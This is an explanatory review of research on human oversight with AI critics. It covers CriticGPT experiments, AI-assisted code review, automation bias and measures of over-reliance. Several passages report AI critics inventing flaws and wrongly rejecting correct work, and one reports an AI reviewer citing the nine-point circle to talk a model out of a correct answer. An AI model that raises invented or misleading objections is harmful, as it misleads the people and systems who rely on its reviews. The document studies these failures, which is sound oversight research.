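Plotting thoroughness against invented problems gives a curve similar to an ROC curve, except that the invented problems are in reviews of buggy code, so they are not false alarms on sound programs. People working with CriticGPT did better than any point on the curve for CriticGPT alone. Their reviews had fewer invented problems and petty complaints than CriticGPT's at a similar level of thoroughness. This is the best evidence in the experiment that reviewers were judging the critiques and removing some of the bad ones.

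McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would be best for training ChatGPT. To find out, they would have had to collect ratings and train a model at each setting, which was too expensive.

Instructions can shift newer critics' balance between finding problems and avoiding false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues varied their instructions from asking for only the most critical and certain faults to asking for as many findings as possible. When they gave GPT-5 access to the whole code base and let it run code, it found more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. The critic thus got better at telling real problems from false ones, which may or may not help the person reading its critiques.

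Thorough AI reviewers also differ in how many flaws they invent. In *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for AI reviewers of scientific papers, a system called Reviewer2 found 64% of critical flaws, compared with 31% for human reviewers. About 3.6% of the flaws it reported were invented, compared with about 16.2% for another system, CycleReviewer. All the invented flaws were minor, so a person who considered only critical objections would have avoided them.

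That protection is not available everywhere. *RTLReviewBench* found that AI reviewers rarely missed bugs in chip designs but routinely rejected correct designs. Asking the reviewers for their reasoning before their verdict improved the results more than any other change. Chen and colleagues examined the reasons AI models gave for 934 wrongful rejections in their restaurant experiment. When the evidence did not name the restaurant it described, the models cited that uncertainty in about 60% of their reasons. Once every piece of evidence named its restaurant, the models treated a lack of proof as an error in about half of the remaining reasons.

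Objections to correct work can also look expert. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) describes a model that correctly answered 17 to a geometry problem. An AI reviewer cited the nine-point circle, a real geometric construction, to argue that the answer must be smaller. The first model then changed its answer to 7. A person who knows little geometry might have done the same.

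Even a critic that is useful overall can accept wrong solutions and reject correct ones. In *ProofCouncil* (2026), a system for open mathematical problems, critics helped keep out incorrect solutions on almost all problems. But a critic accepted one proof that human referees later rejected, and on another problem it rejected every version of a solution that the referees judged correct, needing only minor revisions.

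OpenAI acknowledged in 2024 that trainers sometimes made labelling mistakes after seeing problems that CriticGPT had invented. The false-alarm rate, meaning how often this happens with correct code, is missing, and test sets that contain only buggy programs cannot measure it.

### "Flawless" answers that the critic doubted

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that one contractor had already rated "flawless". Most of these tasks did not involve code. When a critique identified a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer with the critique in view, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

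The fourfold difference does not measure how much the critiques helped, because the two groups contained different answers. The 24% comes only from answers that CriticGPT had flagged. Suppose there are 1,000 "flawless" answers, and any second contractor would downgrade 60 of them, with or without a critique. If CriticGPT flags 250 answers, including all 60, contractors will downgrade 24% of that group even if they never read the critiques. CriticGPT would then have helped choose which answers to recheck without improving anyone's judgement.

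That is an extreme case, since no critic would pick out every bad answer. But McAleese and colleagues did find that focusing on answers with highly scored critiques increased the chance of catching a problem.

There is also no independent record of which downgrades were right, so the 24% would include any case where a contractor believed an invented problem. But contractors did not simply defer to the critic. In 76% of cases, they either rejected its objection or thought it too minor to lower the rating much. A cleaner test would be to take the answers that CriticGPT had objected to, show the critiques to a random half of the reviewers, and have experts decide which answers were flawed.

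### Choosing between two answers

Both teams also tried a task that removes the criterion for flagging. The reviewer sees two answers and has to choose the better one. A reviewer who distrusts everything must still pick one, so becoming more suspicious of both answers does not help. If the reviewer has no habit of favouring the first or second answer, discrimination follows directly from accuracy:

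d′ = √2 × z(share of correct choices)

A reviewer who chooses correctly 70% of the time, for example, has a d′ of 0.74.

Before they settled on asking people to write criticisms, Saunders and colleagues tested whether critiques made a single reviewer more accurate, treating the combined judgement of five unaided people as the correct answer. Critiques written by people produced a statistically significant improvement, while the improvement from model-written critiques was small and within the noise. The team dropped the task because detecting any effect took much more work.

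McAleese and colleagues used a firmer standard of correctness. They collected pairs of solutions to programming-competition problems, where one solution passed the problem's tests and the other failed. Contractors saw an AI critique of each solution and had 20 minutes to decide which was correct, without running the code. The researchers reported "broadly negative results". Accuracy was slightly higher with critiques, but the difference was not significant.

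The researchers suspected that the critic had been at a disadvantage. They had sampled many solutions from the model to find pairs that people struggled to tell apart, but the critic had only one attempt at critiquing each solution. It was also an early version, without the search procedure that CriticGPT later used.

Of the founding papers' tests, these two come closest to measuring discrimination, and neither showed a clear benefit from AI critiques. This is a reason not to treat the larger gains in criticisms and thoroughness as proof of better judgement. The results are much weaker evidence about current critics, which are more capable and can run code. Saunders and colleagues' result with human critiques also suggests that reviewers can benefit from this format when the critiques are good enough.

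### Critiques of AI critiques

Wen and colleagues tested whether further rounds of criticism help people judge AI answers. Their earlier rounds had used answers and critiques by people, but in this experiment Qwen models wrote both. The questions were hard multiple-choice items from Chinese school mathematics exams and a reading test for university students of English. Most participants could not answer them reliably alone. The table converts the published percentages into correct answers out of 64:

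| Questions and model | Alone | With two AI answers | With two AI critiques as well | With critiques of those critiques as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, smaller model | 28 | 34 | 36 | 35 |
| Mathematics, larger model | 28 | 44 | 45 | 42 |
| English, smaller model | 22 | 38 | 43 | 41 |
| English, larger model | 22 | 43 | 41 | 46 |

Most of the improvement came from seeing the AI's answers. Adding AI critiques produced six more correct answers out of 256 across the four rows, and the next layer of criticism produced one fewer. Chance could easily account for both changes.

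Wen and colleagues were more hopeful, because people usually scored higher than the AI had in the previous round. That is encouraging for human oversight, but people could have beaten the AI by combining its answers with their own knowledge. The researchers had also removed questions that a model always got right or always got wrong, so the results provide little evidence about whether critiques lead people to doubt answers that a model always gets right.

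### What people do with answers that are right

The following table sets out which of the four outcomes from signal detection theory each experiment measured.

| Experiment | Hits and misses on flawed work | False alarms and correct passes on sound work |
|---|---|---|
| Saunders and colleagues, planted flaws | Yes: hits rose from 27% to 45% | No sound summaries |
| Saunders and colleagues, model summaries | Mixed with flags on sound work | Mixed with flags on flawed work |
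| McAleese and colleagues, known bugs | Yes, through bugs caught and ratings of thoroughness | No sound programs |
| McAleese and colleagues, "flawless" answers | Mixed with flags on sound work | Mixed with flags on flawed work |
| Wen and colleagues, AI answers | Combined into one accuracy score | Combined into one accuracy score |

Researchers now pay more attention to false positives when they test AI critics without human reviewers. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), for example, reports a false-positive rate beside every figure for errors found. Some recent experiments with people also include answers known to be right, but they tested a kind of AI help other than the usual critique.

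Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested something close to AI critiques. They gave 192 people difficult questions with two possible answers. Participants could discuss each question with a version of GPT-4 that was right 75% of the time, and they knew it was usually but not always right. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both answers, so they saw a case against whichever answer the model favoured.

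Those arguments made people more accurate on questions that the model had got wrong, but not more accurate overall. The arguments may have made people more willing to reject any of the model's answers, so that they also rejected more correct ones, which offset the gain. Or the benefit may have been real but too small to show up in overall accuracy, since only a quarter of the model's answers were wrong.

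A critique normally presents only the case against a piece of work, and one-sided arguments did not improve people's judgements in a related experiment. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tested people on questions about ten scientific and technological discoveries. Their judgements improved when two debaters defended opposing answers. When a single expert argued for one answer, accuracy barely changed, going from 51.25% to 48.75%. A reviewer with a critique may be better placed than these judges, because the reviewer can often check the objection against the work itself.

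In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items with known answers. Some people worked alone, some saw three candidate answers from an AI model, each with a short rationale, and some worked through smaller subtasks that a model had mostly filled in. Overall accuracy, based on the most common answer among three people, was 62.5% without help, 61.7% with candidate answers and 64.5% with subtasks.

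In one part of the experiment, people judged whether an AI agent's detailed plan was safe. They correctly identified 89.7% of the unsafe plans without help, 81.2% with candidate answers, and 84.9% with subtasks. Accuracy on safe plans rose with both kinds of help, so people missed more unsafe plans but raised fewer false alarms, as they would if they had become more reluctant to object. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparisons are observational, so the AI help may not have caused the change. If it did, it made people flag less, whereas the usual worry about critiques is that they make people flag more. An overall accuracy score would not have shown the increase in missed unsafe plans.

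## What changes when programmers review code with AI comments in hand?

Before a software team adopts a change to its code, a colleague usually reads the change and comments on anything that needs fixing. Some comments are about bugs, but more are about working code that will be hard to maintain. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues tested how an AI review affects this work. Like OpenAI's team with CriticGPT, they planted known issues, but they also recorded which lines each reviewer commented on.

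### Three ways to review the same programs

The team planted 48 issues in six small programs, each with a Java and a Python version. Fourteen were functional defects, and the other 34 were maintenance problems, such as duplicated code or documentation that did not match the program. Twenty-nine developers, who averaged 11 years of programming experience, produced 72 reviews, 24 in each of three conditions.

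In the first condition, the developers had no help. In the second, they started from a review by ChatGPT, using GPT-4, and could keep, edit or delete its comments and add their own. In the third, they started from a review that named every planted issue and nothing else. The researchers had written this review themselves and had ChatGPT rephrase it, but they told the developers it was machine-made.

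| Average per review, unless stated | No help | ChatGPT review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the review provided | none | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Provided issues that the developer kept | none | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| All issues the developer reported | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Issues the developer added (by subtraction) | 7.7 | 4.7 | 5.6 |
| Planted issues found | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | nearly all |
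| Minutes spent | 42 | 56 | 57 |

Developers who started with ChatGPT's review reported about 50% more issues than developers who started without a review, but they found the same share of the planted issues. ChatGPT's reviews already contained 42% of the planted issues.

The AI review did not save time either. Reviews tended to take longer with it, though the differences were not statistically significant. Developers had to read each comment and check it against the code, even when every comment was right. Their confidence in their own reviews was similar across the three conditions, at 3.5, 3.7 and 3.8 out of 5.

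### Staying near the marked lines

A developer who searched the code as usual and then added ChatGPT's valid comments could have found more than 50% of the planted issues. If the issues ChatGPT found were unrelated to the ones people find, the two together would catch 71%. If ChatGPT found only issues that people would have found anyway, the total would stay at 50%. The actual result was at the bottom of this range. Developers found about one in seven of the planted issues that ChatGPT had missed, though this estimate is rough because the 50% is a median and ChatGPT's own rate of 42% is a mean. ChatGPT missed, for example, a serious bug in a program that converted numbers to hexadecimal using base 8 instead of base 16.

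Complete overlap could explain that result even if people searched as usual, but the lines they commented on suggest that they searched differently. Across all 24 reviews in each condition, developers without help commented on 484 different lines, those with ChatGPT's review on 371, and those with the complete review on 407. A single review covered about as many lines in every condition. The totals were lower with help because developers who started from the same AI review tended to comment on the same places. In one program, three unaided developers raised eight issues on lines that neither of the other two had mentioned, while three developers with ChatGPT's review raised three such issues.

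This especially hurts teams that use more than one reviewer. A second reviewer helps by noticing what the first missed, but two people who start from the same AI review are more likely to miss the same things.

Reviewers' attention is easy to steer even without AI. Tufano and colleagues cite an experiment by Fregnan and colleagues in which 106 people were more likely to find bugs in the files they inspected first. In another, by Spadini and colleagues, existing review comments helped people find certain kinds of bugs they would otherwise have overlooked.

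### More comments at the same hit rate

The hit rate stayed at 50%, so there is no sign that the developers got better at telling real problems from harmless code. A lower threshold for flagging doesn't explain the result by itself either, since it should have raised the hit rate along with the number of comments. More likely, the developers became more willing to report minor points because ChatGPT had already written them down, and searched less for other problems.

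The severity ratings support this. Two developers from outside the experiment rated issues from 1 (not necessary to fix before approval) to 3 (serious enough to block the change). The planted issues averaged 2.2, the additional issues that unaided developers found averaged 1.8, and ChatGPT's additional issues averaged 1.6. In one comment, ChatGPT suggested explaining the logic of a method that was already fairly clear. A comment like that is trivial rather than false, so the rise from 7.7 to 11.8 issues is not a rise in false alarms, although some of the extra comments may have been wrong, since the rating scale had no grade for a mistaken one.

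Like OpenAI's tests with planted flaws, this study included no sound programs, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. If unaided developers would wrongly reject 10% of sound programs, their d′ is 1.28. With the AI review, it could have fallen to 0.84 if that rate doubled, or risen to 1.64 if the rate halved, perhaps because the review reassured developers about unusual but correct code.

The sample is also small. In the team's regression, ChatGPT's review had almost no effect on the odds of finding a planted issue, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about half the odds to about double. A developer who finds 50% of the planted issues without help could therefore find anywhere from 33% to 66% with it. The researchers warn that the study may have been too small and call for replications.

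In the complete-review condition, developers found nearly every issue because the review already listed them. They would have scored the same by accepting every comment unread, so the condition doesn't show how well developers can tell good comments from bad.

As in Fenton's study of CAD, reviewers reported more without clearly finding more of what mattered. But most of the extra recalls in Fenton's study were false alarms, while many of the extra comments here were about minor issues.

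### Stronger AI reviewers

GPT-4 is a weak reviewer by current standards. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) gave AI reviewers 1,000 past changes to open-source projects, each with a bug that people had later confirmed. The best, Claude Opus 5, named the bug in its top five comments 71.9% of the time, compared with 47.7% for a model from five months earlier. Claude Opus 5 also named 64.2% of the bugs that people had discovered only after accepting the change, so current AI comments often contain information that human reviewers missed. Performance fell by up to 25.5% on a large company's private code, where finding a bug more often required knowledge of the wider project. The test counts only how many known bugs the AI finds, not how often it objects to sound code.

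A better AI review brings developers closer to the complete-review condition, and their hit rate should rise even if their own judgement stays the same. Narrow searching would still be costly. Suppose an AI review names 72% of bugs and the developer accepts every correct comment. A developer who finds one in seven of the remaining bugs reaches 76%. One who searches as thoroughly as without help, and finds half of the remaining bugs, reaches 86%. (The bugs that a strong AI misses may be harder for people too, which would reduce the difference.)

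Nobody has yet measured this with current tools in an experiment like Tufano's. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) cites a literature review that calls human–AI collaboration in code review understudied. Newer studies of people mostly record what they prefer, where they look or how long they take.

In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues observed ten developers at WirelessCar, a Swedish software company. Each developer reviewed two real pull requests (proposed changes awaiting approval) with an assistant based on OpenAI's o4-mini. The assistant gave its review first for one pull request and only answered questions for the other. The researchers chose the second arrangement partly because of the narrowing that Tufano's team had found.

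Most of the developers preferred to have the AI's review first, especially for large or unfamiliar changes. One worried about being "a bit colored" by its suggestions and missing something else. Another guessed that a team that now misses ten issues might miss two with such a tool. The researchers did not count errors, so the study can't show who was right. A respondent quoted in *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), a study of an AI reviewer in industry, similarly worried that reviewers may assume the bot would have mentioned any other problem.

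Eye tracking gives more direct evidence that a label can redirect attention. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners as they reviewed short Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated. Participants looked at the same passages for longer when these were labelled, up to 60% longer for complex code, but their eye movements suggested that they scanned no more thoroughly. An AI comment might have a different effect, because it points to a suspected flaw, while the label only indicated where the code supposedly came from. The files contained planted faults, but the researchers chose not to score whether participants found them.

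Evidence on speed in everyday work is more favourable than Tufano's. GitHub, the site that hosts most open-source projects, introduced an AI reviewer called Copilot Reviewer in February 2025. In *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026) found that projects that adopted it reviewed people's pull requests faster but took longer over those from automated accounts. Adoption also brought in more pull requests, so maintainers had more to review overall. Reviews may have been faster because the comments helped or because people checked less for themselves, and review times alone can't show which.

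### What an acceptance rate measures

The largest body of evidence on human reviewers and AI comments comes from records of which comments people act on. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei et al., 2026) examined 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects. Developers adopted 16.6% of the code changes that AI reviewers suggested and 56.5% of those that human reviewers suggested. But AI reviewers made 88,011 suggestions and human reviewers made 25,673, so developers adopted similar numbers from each, about 14,600 from AI and 14,500 from people.

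The rate also depends heavily on what counts as acceptance. Zhong's team counted a suggestion as accepted only if the edited line ended up closer to the suggested code than to the original and the edit survived in the final version. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) counted a comment as resolved if someone had marked its discussion thread as resolved. By this measure, developers resolved 72.9% of comments from Copilot, 67.2% from Cursor and 54.8% from Codex. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) gives a figure of 40% for a tool at Google.

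A low acceptance rate does not mean most of the comments were wrong. Zhong's team examined 383 rejected AI suggestions that had received a reply. Only 28.7% were incorrect, and in another 24.0% the developer had fixed the code differently, so the AI may well have found a real problem. Cynthia and colleagues read the replies to 470 unresolved comments and found that developers had accepted 114 of them. But only 1,056 of 15,652 unresolved comments received any reply, so the reasons for ignoring the rest are mostly unknown.

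Acceptance also doesn't show that a comment was right or important. The strongest predictor of whether developers resolved a comment was whether it included replacement code they could apply directly. In Tufano's study, developers kept about four-fifths of the issues ChatGPT raised but found no more of the planted issues.

Even a perfect record of acceptance would not reveal discrimination. Suppose an AI reviewer makes 100 comments, of which 60 are right and 40 are wrong, and three developers each accept 60 of them:

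| | Right comments accepted | Wrong comments accepted | Acceptance rate | d′ for judging comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 54 of 60 | 6 of 40 | 60% | 2.32 |
| Developer B | 45 of 60 | 15 of 40 | 60% | 0.99 |
| Developer C | 36 of 60 | 24 of 40 | 60% | 0 |

Developers A and C have identical acceptance rates, but A is good at recognising bad comments and C cannot recognise them at all. Telling them apart requires an independent check of which comments are right. Even then, the d′ in the table covers only the comments the AI made, so it leaves out flaws that neither the AI nor the developer noticed, and sound code that both correctly let pass.

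A false alarm occurs when a developer changes sound code because the AI objected to it, but the records count that accepted comment as a success. The share of comments that developers reject doesn't measure the false-alarm rate, because rejecting a wrong comment avoids a false alarm.

Researchers can also draw opposite conclusions from review records depending on how they classify them. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, compared how often someone independent reviews code written by AI agents and code written by people. Agent-written code received independent review more often than human-written code if the person who had started the agent counted as an independent reviewer, and less often if that person counted as the author. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) cautions that its records show what reviewers visibly do,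 not whether they are correct, and proposes planting known defects in realistic pull requests.

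## What is over-reliance, and how does it differ from a lower criterion?

A programmer who accepts a wrong comment from an AI reviewer may have trusted the AI instead of checking the code, which is called automation bias. Or the programmer may have become more willing to object to any code, whether or not the AI has commented on it, which is called a lower criterion. Both produce more false alarms, but a reviewer with a lower criterion catches more of the flaws that the AI overlooks, while a reviewer who has stopped checking catches fewer.

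### Wrong alerts and missing alerts

Psychologists developed the idea of automation bias in studies of aviation. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on a series of experiments, describes two errors it causes. In a commission error, a person follows a machine's instruction without verifying it, or despite evidence against it. In an omission error, a person fails to notice a problem because the machine did not detect it. A reviewer with AI critiques makes a commission error by accepting an invented flaw, and an omission error by missing a real flaw because no critique mentioned it.

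In one of the experiments, 80 students kept a moving target centred with a joystick while they watched gauges and a map. They had to respond to 100 events over eight simulated flights. Half the students had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. It failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions on six other occasions. The students knew the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

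Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six. The evidence is stronger for missed events (omission errors) than for wrong instructions followed (commission errors), because students without the aid received no wrong instructions and so provide no baseline for the second kind of error. Their near-perfect record on the six events does suggest, however, that the instruments were easy to read.

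Even so, students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for those without it. They underestimated the aid, guessing on average that it announced about 81% of events when it actually announced 94%. People can apparently underestimate an aid and still rely on it instead of checking for themselves.

In a follow-up experiment, Skitka found that neither a second crew member nor an instruction to verify everything reduced either error. Teaching students about the two errors reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but they missed just as many unannounced events. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the research and concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, which affects experts as well as novices. They link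 it to complacency, which is poor monitoring of a machine when other tasks compete for attention. That fits the experiment, where the joystick needed constant attention.

### Trust, reliance and over-reliance

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) treats trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour. A questionnaire about trust therefore doesn't measure reliance. For example, a customer may follow a bank adviser's recommendation without trusting the adviser, or trust the adviser and still reject a particular recommendation.

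Over-reliance means following an aid when it is wrong and one's own judgement would have been right. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) quote much the same definition from Buçinca and colleagues. The second condition is harder to establish, because a reviewer who agrees with a wrong critique might have made the same mistake alone.

The terms are not settled. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of the measures in use, lists competing names for each outcome. For example, a person who starts with a wrong answer and adopts the AI's right one shows "correct AI reliance" under one scheme and "beneficial over-reliance" under another.

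Following an aid into a mistake can be reasonable. Schemmer and colleagues repeat an example from earlier research in which a machine is right 99% of the time and a person only 50%. If the machine's mistakes have no pattern that the person could detect, the person should always accept the machine's answer. The person will then sometimes give up a right answer for a wrong one. The usual definition counts this as over-reliance, even though the person's trust in the machine is justified.

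### Two reviewers with identical scores

A hypothetical example shows how over-reliance can look exactly like a lower criterion. A critic flags 700 of 1,000 flawed items and 300 of 1,000 sound ones. An unaided reviewer flags 600 of the flawed items and 200 of the sound ones, and the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the critic's. Reviewers A and B have the same ability as the unaided reviewer but also see the critic's output.

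| Items flagged by the reviewer | Unaided | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed, critic flagged (700) | 420 | 525 | 630 |
| Sound, critic flagged (300) | 60 | 105 | 225 |
| Flawed, critic silent (300) | 180 | 225 | 120 |
| Sound, critic silent (700) | 140 | 245 | 125 |
| All flawed (1,000) | 600 | 750 | 750 |
| All sound (1,000) | 200 | 350 | 350 |

A and B both have a hit rate of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 35%, so both have a d′ of 1.06 and a c of −0.14. A researcher who looked only at these figures would conclude that both had lowered their criterion.

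That is true only of A, who flags 75% of flawed items and 35% of sound ones whatever the critic does. Among the flaws the critic misses, A finds 45 more than the unaided reviewer, and B finds 60 fewer. A and B each miss 250 flaws in total, and the critic also missed 75 of A's and 180 of B's. A is therefore far more useful than B to an employer who relies on a human to catch what the critic misses.

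Calculating d′ separately for the items the critic flagged and the items it passed shows how A and B differ. A's d′ is 1.06 in both groups, close to the unaided reviewer's 1.09. B's is 0.61 for flagged items and 0.67 for passed items. B has become worse at judging the work, but the critic's information makes up for the loss, so B's overall score hardly changes.

### Missing more flaws can be the right choice

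In the earlier example of the contingent-criterion model, the best possible user of such a critic would find only 124 of the 300 flaws that the critic missed. B found 120, so B deserves little blame for missing the rest.

B's main problem is false alarms. B wrongly flags 225 of the 300 sound items that the critic flagged, compared with 176 for the best user, and 125 of the 700 that the critic passed, compared with 65. B adjusts to the critic by about the right amount but no longer looks carefully at the work. A rise in omission errors doesn't prove automation bias, since a reviewer who checks carefully and gives the critic its proper weight will also make more of them.

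The common measures of reliance give quite different results for these reviewers. In the following table, the critic's silence counts as a verdict that the item is sound. Another assumption is that A and B first gave the unaided reviewer's answers and then changed as few as necessary.

| Measure | Unaided | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Best user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all items | 70% | 70% | 70% | 76% |
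| Same verdict as the critic | 58% | 58% | 81% | 81% |
| Correct where the critic is wrong | 70% | 70% | 33% | 41% |
| Correct where the critic is right | 70% | 70% | 86% | 91% |
| Disagreements in which the reviewer switches to the critic's verdict | – | 18% | 54% | 55% |
| Right advice adopted after a wrong first answer | – | 25% | 54% | 69% |
| Wrong advice rejected after a right first answer | – | 89% | 46% | 59% |

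### Agreement, and accuracy when the AI is wrong

The rate of agreement with the AI is the easiest measure to collect, but it can't distinguish B from the best user. Benk and Miller add that it can hide a shift in criterion. Campagner et al. (2026) analysed about 15,000 decisions by 330 clinicians in four medical studies and found that agreement of up to 81% concealed differences in how appropriately clinicians relied on the AI.

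Accuracy on items where the AI is wrong is more informative. It requires only a record of which items the AI got wrong, not a first answer, and it separates A from B. However, even the best user's accuracy falls from 70% to 41% on these items, so the drop has to be weighed against the gain where the AI is right. Schemmer and colleagues add that the measure does not distinguish people the AI misled from those who would have been wrong anyway.

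*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) used a control group to measure over-reliance. In the study, 66 law students checked debt-collection cases in which the person sued had not responded. Half worked alone, while the others saw an AI's verdict on each legal requirement, with quotations from the case files. The researchers counted over-reliance when a student with the AI followed wrong advice on a requirement that an unaided student had judged correctly.

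They found some over-reliance on most requirements, although students caught most of the AI's mistakes. Yet discrimination improved. For minor defects, the most numerous kind, the hit rate rose from 86% to 89% and the false-alarm rate fell from 31% to 18%, raising d′ from 1.58 to 2.14. There were only 44 such defects, so the change in the hit rate amounts to about one case, and most of the gain came from wrongly rejecting fewer sound cases.

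Comparing different people also creates some apparent over-reliance by chance. Suppose two students are each right 85% of the time and neither is influenced by the AI. If their mistakes are unrelated, the student in the AI group will be wrong and the other right on about 13% of requirements. The researchers would count those cases as over-reliance whenever the AI was also wrong.

### Who changes their mind, and when

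Asking each person for an answer before and after the advice avoids comparing different people. Schemmer and colleagues propose two measures based on the answers that people change:

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = wrong first answers corrected by following right advice ÷ all wrong first answers that met right advice

Relative self-reliance (RSR) = right first answers kept despite wrong advice ÷ all right first answers that met wrong advice

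A person who always knew when to switch would score 100% on both measures. Someone who never switches scores 0% on the first and 100% on the second, and someone who always switches scores the reverse. Neither measure means much without the other, for the same reason that a hit rate means little without a false-alarm rate.

For example, Schemmer and colleagues asked 199 people whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with an AI's verdict. They chose the reviews so that the AI was right on half. Among people who saw only the verdict, RSR was 72% and RAIR was 30%. The researchers took the high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But the same group also rejected 70% of the advice that would have corrected their mistakes, so they were mostly just reluctant to switch.

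Signal detection theory makes the comparison easier. If a hit means adopting right advice and a false alarm means adopting wrong advice, then

d′ for advice = z(RAIR) + z(RSR)

In the hotel experiment, d′ was 0.04 for people who saw only the AI's verdict. Another group, who also saw the words that had most influenced the AI, had a RAIR of 39% and an RSR of 69%, which gives a d′ of 0.23. They may have become slightly better at recognising good advice, but they also switched more readily, and the rise in RAIR was only just significant (p = 0.05). The two groups' trust ratings were almost identical.

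Researchers who look at only one of the two measures can easily mistake more switching for better judgement. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people whose explanations included examples had a higher RAIR than those who saw only which features had influenced the AI, but a lower RSR than those who received no explanation. They seem to have become more willing to follow the AI whether or not it was right.

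RAIR and RSR leave out every item on which the first answer and the advice agree because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains, nobody can tell from such an item whether the person relied on the AI. When reviewer A lowers the criterion, both measures therefore leave out 150 of A's 300 new flags, since the critic and A's first answer had both passed those items. Of those 150 flags, 105 are false alarms.

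The flags that remain make A seem to tell good advice from bad, with an RAIR of 25%, an RSR of 89% and a d′ for advice of 0.57, even though A ignored the critic completely. This happens because A flagged more of everything, and A's new flags on items that the critic flagged look like decisions to follow it. B's d′ for advice is 0, because B adopts right and wrong advice equally often. A control group that answers twice without seeing any advice would show how much people change their minds anyway.

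Asking reviewers to commit to a verdict before they see a critique may also change the behaviour under study, because they cannot let the critique replace their own first check. In most workplaces reviewers have the critique from the start, so this procedure could make over-reliance look rarer than it is.

### Better results without better judgement

People can become more accurate just by following the AI more often. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) gives a formula for a person's accuracy after advice, assuming that the person's mistakes and the AI's are unrelated:

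accuracy = P × Q + P × (1 − Q) × (1 − W) + (1 − P) × Q × R

P is the person's accuracy without the AI, and Q is the AI's accuracy. When the two disagree, R is the share of right advice the person adopts, and W is the share of wrong advice the person adopts. The three terms cover items that both get right, items where the person rejects wrong advice, and items where the person accepts a correction.

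Suppose a person is right 60% of the time and the AI is right 90% of the time. If the person adopts 30% of the AI's right advice and 30% of its wrong advice, their accuracy is 69%. If they adopt 90% of each, their accuracy rises to 87%, even though they still can't tell good advice from bad. If the person and the AI were equally accurate, switching to the AI's answer at random wouldn't change the person's accuracy, however often they did it.

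*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* argues that research often confuses how people rely on AI with how good their decisions are. A recent experiment shows how this confusion might arise. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised "appropriate reliance" by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. The term usually means following right advice and rejecting wrong advice. But the explanations' effect on how often people followed the AI did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. The researchers warn against reading the gain as evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

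### Relying too much or choosing badly

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) objects to the usual definition of over-reliance because it uses hindsight to classify each decision. The definition can also lead to contradictory conclusions. If people with AI help do worse than the AI alone, they appear to rely on it too little. Yet in several such experiments, most of the loss came from accepting the AI's wrong answers, which the usual definition counts as relying on it too much.

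Guo and colleagues instead define a person's reliance level as the share of all disagreements in which they choose the AI's answer. They compare it with the level of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and always picks the answer more likely to lead to the better outcome. People over-rely if their level is higher than the ideal and under-rely if it is lower.

The framework then divides the cost of imperfect decisions into two parts. It uses four scores:

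- **Best score:** what the ideal decision-maker would achieve.
- **Baseline:** the result of always following the AI or always following the person, whichever is better.
- **Constrained score:** the best anyone could achieve at the person's own reliance level.
- **Actual score:** what the person achieved.

Reliance loss = (best score − constrained score) ÷ (best score − baseline)

Discrimination loss = (constrained score − actual score) ÷ (best score − baseline)

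The reliance loss is the drop in performance from following the AI too often or too rarely, and the discrimination loss is the drop from following it on the wrong items. This resembles the distinction between criterion and discrimination, applied to the choice between two answers.

Reviewer B sided with the critic in 54% of disagreements and the best user did so in 55%, so B's reliance loss is practically zero. B scored 70%, the same as the baseline, while the best score is 76%, so B's discrimination loss is about 100%. B doesn't over-rely on the critic by this definition, but by the usual one B over-relied on it 225 times, and even the best user did so 172 times.

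This difference affects what an employer should do. Telling B to trust the critic less would not help, because B already gives it about the right weight. B needs to examine the work more carefully. Guo and colleagues reached a similar conclusion when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people with AI help did better than people or AI alone. They found that relying on the AI too much or too little explained only a small part of the remaining loss.

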